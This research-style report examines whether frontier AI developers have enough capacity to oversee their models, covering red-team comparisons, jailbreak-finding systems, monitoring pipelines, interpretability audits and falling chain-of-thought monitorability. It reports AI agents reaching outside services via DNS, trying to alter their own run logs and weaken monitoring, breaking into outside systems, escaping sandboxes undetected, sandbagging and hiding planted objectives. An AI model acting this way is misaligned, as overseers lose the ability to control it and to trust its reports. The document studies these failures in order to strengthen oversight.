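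Robinson mainly argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its protections in response, and that this guarantees occasional failures, which grow with the models' abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as calling former colleagues smart and hard-working, so the complaint is more about how the company operates than about its people. Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that a single human mistake is not enough to cause a disaster.

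Redundant evaluations help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose one team misses 10% of dangerous models and a second team misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 5% of dangerous models get past both. But if the second team reruns the first team's tests, it will tend to miss the same models and add almost nothing. Redundancy also matters within a team, because if only one person knows how to run a test, the team can't run it after that person resigns.

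Robinson wrote of this kind of safety work that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese paraphrase of the essay, reports that Robinson never had a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. One person's colleagues are a small sample, but OpenAI could easily respond by describing the backgrounds of its safety staff.

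OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin reports that it also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This is close to a capacity condition, but OpenAI did not say how it measures what it can manage, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping its word.

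In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests. This suggests that the company does not ignore its evaluators, at least when the result is a clear failure. OpenAI was also deciding on another model within about a month of releasing the last, which is very little time to replace an experienced person.

Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's resignation. Whatever the reasons, a company that loses four safety staff in such a short time has grounds to check whether it can still do all the tests it did for the previous model. A staffing minimum would force that check. It might do less about the company's culture, which Robinson blames rather than a missing rule, because a fully staffed team can still rush its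 work.

### What outside evaluators can replace

Outside evaluators include AISI, METR, Apollo and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government. They add expertise and are more likely than a second internal team to make different mistakes from the first.

Their time is limited, however. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same for all twelve companies with published frameworks, twice a year, would take 660 person-weeks, or about fourteen people working full time. That is a small number for the AI industry, but these studies would cover only one question at each company. Testing every major model for every severe risk would take many more people.

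Outside groups also depend on the access developers give them. Apollo could not compare how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of being tested, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. It had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead.

Apollo tested a nearly finished version of Astra, so the results came too late to inform most decisions before the release. To evaluate earlier capability steps, a developer needs its own evaluators or outside evaluators who work inside the company throughout development.

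Outside evaluators can also be double counted. If five developers each count the same outside team toward their oversight capacity, and all finish a model in the same month, the team may be too busy to evaluate four of the models. A capacity condition should therefore credit a developer only for outside evaluators who have set aside time for its model.

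## Red-team expertise

A developer can measure a red team's skill by giving it the same target as another group of attackers and comparing what the two find. This works even if nobody knows how many weaknesses the target has. Because the target stays the same while the team changes, the result is direct evidence about the team. No comparison in GPT-6 Astra's testing met this condition.

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind in 2026 on its classifiers, the filters that check conversations with Claude and block dangerous ones. An input that gets past these filters is called a jailbreak. Anthropic had already cited red-teaming as evidence that the filters worked, including large-scale attacks on earlier versions and newer tests by its staff and outside partners.

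### The goal and the result

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company set a target on 19 February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or exceed the collective abilities of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic thought it might one day face attackers too sophisticated for a bounty to simulate, including large teams working for governments. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of success.

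Anthropic would judge success with a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. It marked the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the list of current goals on 19 October. By then it had built an automated system, later named Anvil, that runs many copies of Claude in parallel to attack the filters.

Anthropic compared Anvil with human participants in bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Both tried to get answers to the same eight questions past the same three generations of filters from Anthropic's products, which makes 24 pairs of question and filter. Anvil did better than the best human submission in 23 pairs and equally well in one. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

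Some models get only days of testing before release, so a red team that needs seven weeks would find most of its jailbreaks too late to influence the release decision.

The result also shows how much a pass depends on who did the testing. In January, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a new version of the filters. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That standard is stricter than the later comparison's, and the filters may have differed, so the two results do not conflict. But a company relying only on its bounty results would have thought its filters considerably stronger than they were.

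### How strong the reference group was

Anvil's win over hundreds of people may have been easier than it sounds. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's fuller account of Anvil, describes one bounty on the biological filters in which participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, about the work of one and a half full-time people. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. If the other bounties went similarly, the human results Anvil had to beat were often weak. But Anvil also did well in absolute terms, since its jailbreaks yielded significantly harmful information within two days. It was also more effective than the participants for the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more of them.

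The size of a group is a poor guide to its strength when very few of its members succeed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long contest in February 2025 in which 339 researchers logged over 300,000 chat interactions and only four teams won prizes. If each winning team was one person, a random group of 50 from the same pool would have had about a 47% chance of including any of them. A developer could therefore easily recruit 50 red-teamers without getting anyone good enough.

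Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited applications from experienced red-teamers and people who had shown skill at finding jailbreaks. They chose to take part, worked for prizes and could stop whenever they liked, whereas a government team could work full time for a year and include weapons scientists. The danger from experts is real. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. If a red team outperforms the bounty participants, that is therefore good evidence that it can anticipate skilled amateurs and freelancers, but weak evidence that it can anticipate states.

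Participants and Anvil also tended to find different attack strategies. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only participants used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for those that only participants used. Even so, a developer that replaced its bounty with Anvil would lose some variety in attacks.

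The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both sides missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample twice and counting how many animals turn up both times. If the humans and Anvil found strategies independently, the same method gives

total strategies ≈ (48 × 36) / 30 ≈ 58

which would leave about four that neither side found. Both sides probably found the easy strategies, though, so the true number is likely higher. Anthropic's samples may also have left out some strategies that one side did use.

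### What the comparison left out

Anthropic's goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison included only the biological filters. The company's scaling policy describes the goal even more broadly, as better red-teaming of its "deployment safeguards", which include access controls and other measures besides filters.

A contest to beat the filters tests them only when they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to models through a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of the vendors that supplied them. Skill at finding jailbreaks would not have revealed this gap, because the contractors did not need a jailbreak. To find such a gap, a red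 team must examine the whole company, including who has access to what, which takes different skills from attacking a filter.

Anthropic also built Anvil, ran the bounties, chose the comparison and declared the goal met. No outside body graded the result. The company was fairly open about this and published enough detail for readers to see some of the weaknesses, but readers cannot check the severity scores because publishing working jailbreaks would be dangerous. An outside judge would need access to the jailbreaks and enough knowledge of biology to tell how harmful the answers were.

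### Expert teams and automated attackers

Anthropic's comparisons on hacking show how much the results depend on the judge's rules. Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, for the models Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. On individual hacking tasks, according to 智东西, they tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported breaking through in 11. Anthropic accepted only two of these because a less protected model had helped to write or run the attack in the other nine. Anvil succeeded in all 24 under this strict rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each time.

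The strict rule makes sense for measuring a filter, since it counts only what the protected model did. But a real attacker would use a second model for the parts that the first one refused. The experts counted half of their attempts as successes, while Anthropic counted 9%. Anvil wins by either count, but the choice of rule could decide a closer comparison, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing the results.

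In another test, attackers tried to get models to reveal reasoning that Anthropic hides from users. Human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak, and Anvil needed 435. The worst leaks each found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was speed and coverage.

This is a large change from the summer of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported on a hacking contest in which five of eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges, while 12% of the human teams solved all 20. Anthropic noted at the time that Claude lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. The contest tested hacking rather than getting past a model's safeguards, so it is only a rough baseline. Still, the comparison suggests that a 2025 staffing rule requiring human red-teamers for the hardest work would already need review.

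Requiring a developer to have an automated red team would not be enough, however. Anthropic's previous best system and Anvil would both meet that requirement, but on similar budgets, the older system completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks against protected models and Anvil completed 118.

Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a more capable Claude model, so this part of Anthropic's oversight capacity may grow along with the models it has to test. But the attacking model's own safeguards blocked 97% of the red-team sessions when Anthropic left them on, so an outside group with ordinary access to Claude could not do the same work. It would need Anthropic's permission to use a model without those safeguards, and the computing power to run many copies of it.

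Red-team results are more useful if they predict what happens with real users. Anthropic has some evidence that they do, from the filters that protect hidden reasoning. As it improved the filters, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. Over the same period, the success rate of real attempts to extract reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on the related model Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time, so it does not credit Anvil with the whole fall. Still, the red-team and real-world results improved together. That would be hard to check for biological weapons, where real attempts are rare and a single success could be a catastrophe.

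### How much subject knowledge matters

Pairing prompt engineers with subject experts, as Anthropic planned to do, helps red teams judge a model's answers correctly. A red-teamer without training in biology may mistake a confident but useless answer for a serious leak of dangerous information, or overlook a detail that a weapons programme was missing.

Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small study in which novices planned weapons-related tasks, some with a model's help. The model improved their plans somewhat, but even the best contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Recognising such mistakes takes expertise, but even Anthropic's expert red-teamers came to mixed conclusions about the model. A developer that relies on a single biologist may therefore get a verdict that another biologist would dispute.

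Knowledge of the safeguards also matters, and testers can acquire it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers found more complex weaknesses after working with the company for a sustained period. They also had direct access to the filters' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. It is hard to tell how much of their success came from experience and how much from access, and Anthropic gave no figures for either.

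None of these tests measured how much more experts find than novices when both have the same filters and the same amount of time. The case for subject experts therefore rests mainly on the nature of the work and on small studies, and it does not support a rule such as "at least three biologists". Anvil's results make such a rule even harder to justify, because a team with excellent biologists could still find fewer jailbreaks than software does.

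### A goal that no decision waited for

Anthropic's goal had much of what a capacity condition needs. It set a performance measure, a level to reach and a date, and the company published the outcome. But no step to more capable models depended on meeting it. In its scaling policy, Anthropic lists the goal among its plans for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and describes such goals as "not hard commitments". In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out these goals, Anthropic (2026) only expected to have met most of them by the time its models reached that level.

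Anthropic met the goal five weeks before it announced that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so a rule tying the two together would not have delayed the company. Without such a rule, it could have missed the goal and kept training and releasing models, or moved the date, as it did with a security goal on the same roadmap.

Anthropic could turn the goal into a capacity condition by promising not to release a model above a stated level of biological ability until its red team had outperformed the bounty participants against that model's filters. Anthropic took the goal off its roadmap after meeting it once, but it would have to repeat the test because the result applies only to one summer's filters and participants, and future participants will have better AI tools.

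Such a rule would also give the company a reason to keep its bounty weak, since small prizes and short deadlines would make the participants easier to beat. Someone outside the company should set the bounty's terms, or at least confirm that it attracted serious attackers. The company would still need a separate condition on the filters, because a red team can meet its target by finding serious jailbreaks that nobody has fixed.

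## Monitoring and interpretability tools

Monitoring a model in use can reveal weaknesses that evaluators and red-teamers missed before release. Software does most of this monitoring. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. People then deal with what the monitor flags. An unchanged monitor can become much less effective when the model it watches improves.

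### From log to action

Monitoring has four steps: software records what a model does, an automated monitor flags suspicious activity, a person reviews the alert, and someone acts on it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to end the run.

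Monitoring requires a complete log of model activity. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

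The log also has to be protected from tampering by the model. Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, mentions that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Still, companies need security engineers as well as storage to keep reliable logs.

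A company that relies on a monitor to flag behaviour needs to know how often the monitor is wrong. AISI revised its monitor for detecting cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests its own system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. Outside reviewers can still find problems. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its agents internally.

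Reviewers need time, access to the full record and enough knowledge of the work to tell an odd but authorised command from an attempt to get around a restriction. The last step is stopping the model, which requires a person with the authority to stop it and a technical means of doing so.

Harmful behaviour gets stopped only if every link works. If L is the chance that the log captures it, F the chance that the monitor flags what the log captured, R the chance that a reviewer recognises it, and A the chance that someone then acts in time, the chance of stopping it is

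P(stopped) = L × F × R × A

If oversight depends on four independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole process works about 66% of the time. Improving the monitor from 90% to 99% raises this only to 72%. A company that reports only its monitor's detection rate may therefore make its oversight look better than it is. It would learn more by staging a harmless simulated incident and seeing whether anyone stops it.

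*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check specific claims, for instance that its monitors cover all internal use, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trustworthy. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other means of containment, so a developer could pass every check and still be slow to stop an agent.

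### How many people the alerts need

The number of reviewers depends on how much the model does, how often the monitor flags it, and how long each alert takes:

reviewers = sessions per day × share flagged × hours per alert / productive hours per reviewer

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor flags 0.1% of them. That gives 1,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, they take about 333 hours to review, which requires about 56 reviewers with six productive hours a day. The table, which also uses invented figures, shows how the number of reviewers needed changes.

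| Sessions per day | Share flagged | Alerts per day | Review hours | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 333 | 56 |
| 3 million | 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 556 |

The 56 reviewers are the people on duty each day. To cover weekends with staff who work five days a week, the company would need about 78 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Fifty-six reviewers can handle 1,008 alerts a day, which leaves almost no slack, so a single day with 1,100 alerts would create a backlog that took nearly two weeks to clear.

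If traffic triples and the company hires nobody, about 2,000 alerts a day go unread, and after a month the backlog is close to 60,000. The reviewers could keep up by cutting the time per alert from 20 minutes to less than seven, or the company could make the monitor less sensitive so that it flags only a third as many sessions. Both would hide the shortage of reviewers, because the queue would stay short while the company missed more problems.

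Reviewers also spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Suppose ten of the million sessions are dangerous and the monitor flags nine of them. The other 991 alerts are false, so a reviewer who reads 18 alerts a day sees a real one about once every six working days. Reviewers probably won't stay fully alert under those conditions, and a company can check by adding known dangerous sessions to the queue without telling them.

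The actual volume of transcripts can be far more than people could read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. At 20 minutes each, human reviewers would have needed about three million hours, or roughly 2,000 people working for a year. This was a one-off search and deliberately broad, so its flag rate can't be used to estimate the rate in everyday monitoring. But the numbers support a researcher's remark, reported in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that agents generate too much activity for humans to monitor realistically without more AI.

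OpenAI therefore puts several automated layers before the human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewer model that checks its actions, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. If these layers correctly dismissed 90% of the alerts in the example above, six reviewers would be enough, saving the company 50 salaries. But the layers might also dismiss one of the nine real cases, so whether the savings justify the risk depends on how far AI reviewers can be trusted.

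Monitoring takes computing power as well as staff. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this came at "significant compute cost". The computing power required, like the number of alerts, rises with traffic.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads actions and written reasoning sees only what the model produces. Interpretability tools examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, lists activations as one of four places where overseers can look, alongside written reasoning, actions in the outside world and communication between AI systems.

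The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples that show some property, such as deception, and from examples that do not. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · a + b

is high when the activations a come from a deceptive example and low otherwise. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little cost and can run on everything the model does. However, it looks only for what its makers trained it on, and it may have learned something else that their examples had in common, such as the topic.

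A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at which texts make each feature active, and some features correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can use this method to find things they hadn't thought to look for, but they still have to work out what a feature means. Companies have begun to use simple probes in their products, while the more advanced methods remain mostly experimental.

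These tools can help assess alignment, meaning whether a model has aims or habits that its developer does not want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides this work into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for hidden problems. Interpretability could help address Apollo's doubt about whether Astra behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers can look for internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. If it does, the original result was too reassuring. If it doesn't, the result is somewhat more believable, but the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity.

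### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Wasil and colleagues proposed a test in which developers must use interpretability tools to pick out deceptive models. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar exercise on a small scale. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They invented the flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in synthetic documents that they included in the training data. The model learned to give whatever answers it believed the reward model would favour, even when this meant exploiting flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective when asked about it.

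Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a customer could, and did not find the objective.

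The result fits the expected view that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with less access would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. Three successes out of three also leave a lot of uncertainty about the detection rate, since an approach that worked only 37% of the time would succeed all three times in about 5% of such experiments. The synthetic documents also made the training data an unusually good place to look. If a model picked up a bad objective from subtle incentives in training, there might be no document describing it.

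The experiment is more valuable as a working example of how to measure performance using planted faults. The result reflects a team's particular tools and access, so an outside evaluator who can only send messages to a model should not get credit for what a company's own staff achieved using the weights.

In later work, researchers had an AI agent audit models with planted hidden behaviours, and its success varied greatly with how they had trained the behaviours in. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and extra training to avoid detection made auditing harder still. A company could therefore get a flattering score by planting faults that are easy to find. Interpretability tools could help the agent, but it did best with tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs. A newer technique trains one model to answer questions in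 ordinary language about another model's activations. It has uncovered planted goals, but mainly in relatively small models with artificial faults.

AISI ran an auditing game in December 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One group trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another group tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Good tools and a willing team were not enough here, which is a reason to measure detection directly instead of listing the tools a company owns.

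### Falling monitorability

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from several developers and other organisations, warned that the ability to oversee models through their written reasoning could be lost in several ways. For example, more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, could make the reasoning drift away from readable language. Using the monitoring could also make it less effective. If developers keep reading the reasoning to find and fix faults in their training, they may end up favouring models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such faults.

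AISI has since tracked these properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One such property is how much a model can work out without writing anything down. If a harmful plan takes more reasoning than the model can do silently, it has to write some of it out, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, put the figure for Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, its analysts had expected models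 to exceed 7 minutes only by 2028.

Models are also getting better at controlling how they write their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI gave models instructions such as to reason only in lowercase letters or avoid certain words, and found that they struggled to comply. Forkast reports that the rate of control then rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra on reasoning of the same length. AISI saw a similar improvement, although models still struggled to maintain this control across tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to control their reasoning, and gave no figures for how often they do so unprompted.

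AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

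AISI's 45% figure comes from tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The figure also combines the ability to escape with the ability to avoid detection, so part of the rise may only mean that newer models are better at escaping. The outcome for a company relying on the monitor is the same either way. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex actions, so it remained useful against the behaviour that is hardest to disguise.

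Models' awareness of oversight makes monitoring tools harder to evaluate. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. A monitor may therefore perform differently in ordinary use than in tests.

OpenAI agrees that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking reasoning, so the danger may be mostly in tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. On its own, this result could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, but flag counts become harder to interpret as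 models become harder to monitor.

The causes suggest that this is more than a quirk of one model. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two stand-ins for monitorability: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. They found that silent ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word or word fragment in a text of N of them, then

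perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The work that makes a model more capable in general therefore also lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both stand-ins imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading developer to publish how its models' ability to reason without writing changes with perplexity. That would help overseers forecast, before a training run starts,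 how much of the next model's reasoning they could read.

Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final answer. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons. Researchers had degraded these models on purpose, so it is too early to rely on the method for a frontier model. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

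### Why an old result does not carry over

Suppose the monitor in the staffing example flagged nine of ten dangerous sessions with the old model, but flags only five of ten with a new one. The company has the same software, the same 56 reviewers and the same budget. The number of alerts barely changes, from 1,000 to 996, because nearly all of them were false alarms. Measuring inputs would not reveal that the monitor now misses five times as many dangerous sessions.

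The drop can be much larger, at least under adversarial instructions, as when OpenAI told Astra to sandbag covertly. A company therefore has to retest its monitoring on each new model, with new planted cases, before it widens the model's use. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs. A company whose monitor did badly could add human review, restrict what the agent can reach, or delay wider use.

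A company that does not regularly measure its oversight capacity may not notice a loss. AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and found that many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked.

AISI has applied a capacity condition of this kind to its own work. In August 2026, it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and paused its highest-risk tests of this type. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI promised to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. AISI resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. The condition applied to testing, not to training or releasing a model, and AISI has no products to launch, so waiting was easier for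 it than it would be for a developer.

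## Whether AI systems can count as overseers

Models already do much of the monitoring at leading developers, along with a growing part of the red-teaming and some of the risk analysis. A minimum number of human staff could therefore be a poor measure of a company's oversight capacity. It would leave out Anthropic's automated red team, for instance, which finds more jailbreaks than people do. But if AI systems count, a company can raise its total by starting a thousand more copies of one in an afternoon, so the rule needs a way to decide how much each copy adds.

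An AI reviewer adds oversight capacity if the overseers together catch more problems when it is included. This depends mainly on how capable the reviewer is compared with the model it watches, and on whether it makes different mistakes from the other overseers.

### Models watching other models

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz on the report that Anthropic published in August 2026, quotes the company's account of how it monitors its own staff's use of its models. Claude Opus 4.6 reads much of what the models write for internal users. The newer Opus 4.8 reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a model in a common coding tool might do something with serious effects. A further stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. At 20 minutes each, that would take them 17 hours, so a headcount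 would record less than half of one full-time reviewer.

The filter keeps the human workload this small by cutting false alarms roughly 185-fold. But in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems, so the list left for people to read may be short partly because the software missed problems that belonged on it.

Opus 4.6 is also considerably less capable than Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. A developer may have good reasons to use an older model as a monitor, since it costs less to run and staff know more about its faults. However, the newer model may be able to evade its monitoring.

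### A contest between overseer and overseen

Scalable oversight is research into ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. The methods that *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists include debate between models and models that criticise their own work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such supervision would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", a usually stronger system that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

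P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the other system's rating minus the overseer's. An evenly matched overseer wins half the time. One that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%.

These ratings measure skill in one role in one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They proposed that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. On the rising part,

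skill = s₀ + α(g − g₀)

where g is general ability, g₀ is the level at which skill starts to rise, s₀ is the skill below that level, and α is how much skill each extra point of ability brings. If α is 0.5 for overseers and 1 for attackers, a gain of 100 points in general ability on both sides leaves the overseer 50 points further behind.

Engels and colleagues checked this pattern on a simple counting game, then had language models play four games that resemble oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseer starts 400 points behind in general ability.

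| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains from more general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Overseers only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model put in a program | Both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
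| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseers only | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from trends in the ratings instead of observing them in play. Debate has by far the highest, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so this is close to no oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked; the working ones were no harder to spot.

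The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every check succeeds. Suppose that overseer and attacker are evenly matched at equal general ability, that each point of ability adds a point of skill in either role, and that the target is 400 points stronger than the trusted model. Direct oversight then succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time and the whole chain 5.8%. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point head start, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%. A chain can therefore help when overseers already have an advantage, but in the first example it lowers the chance of success.

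Developers would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of models brought a 10% chance of losing control for good, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations.

These experiments are too simple to estimate a real company's chance of success. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, whereas a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it better. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The chain calculation also multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent. The method is more useful than the results, because a developer could use it to measure how fast its own monitors improve with general ability and how fast its models get better at evading them.

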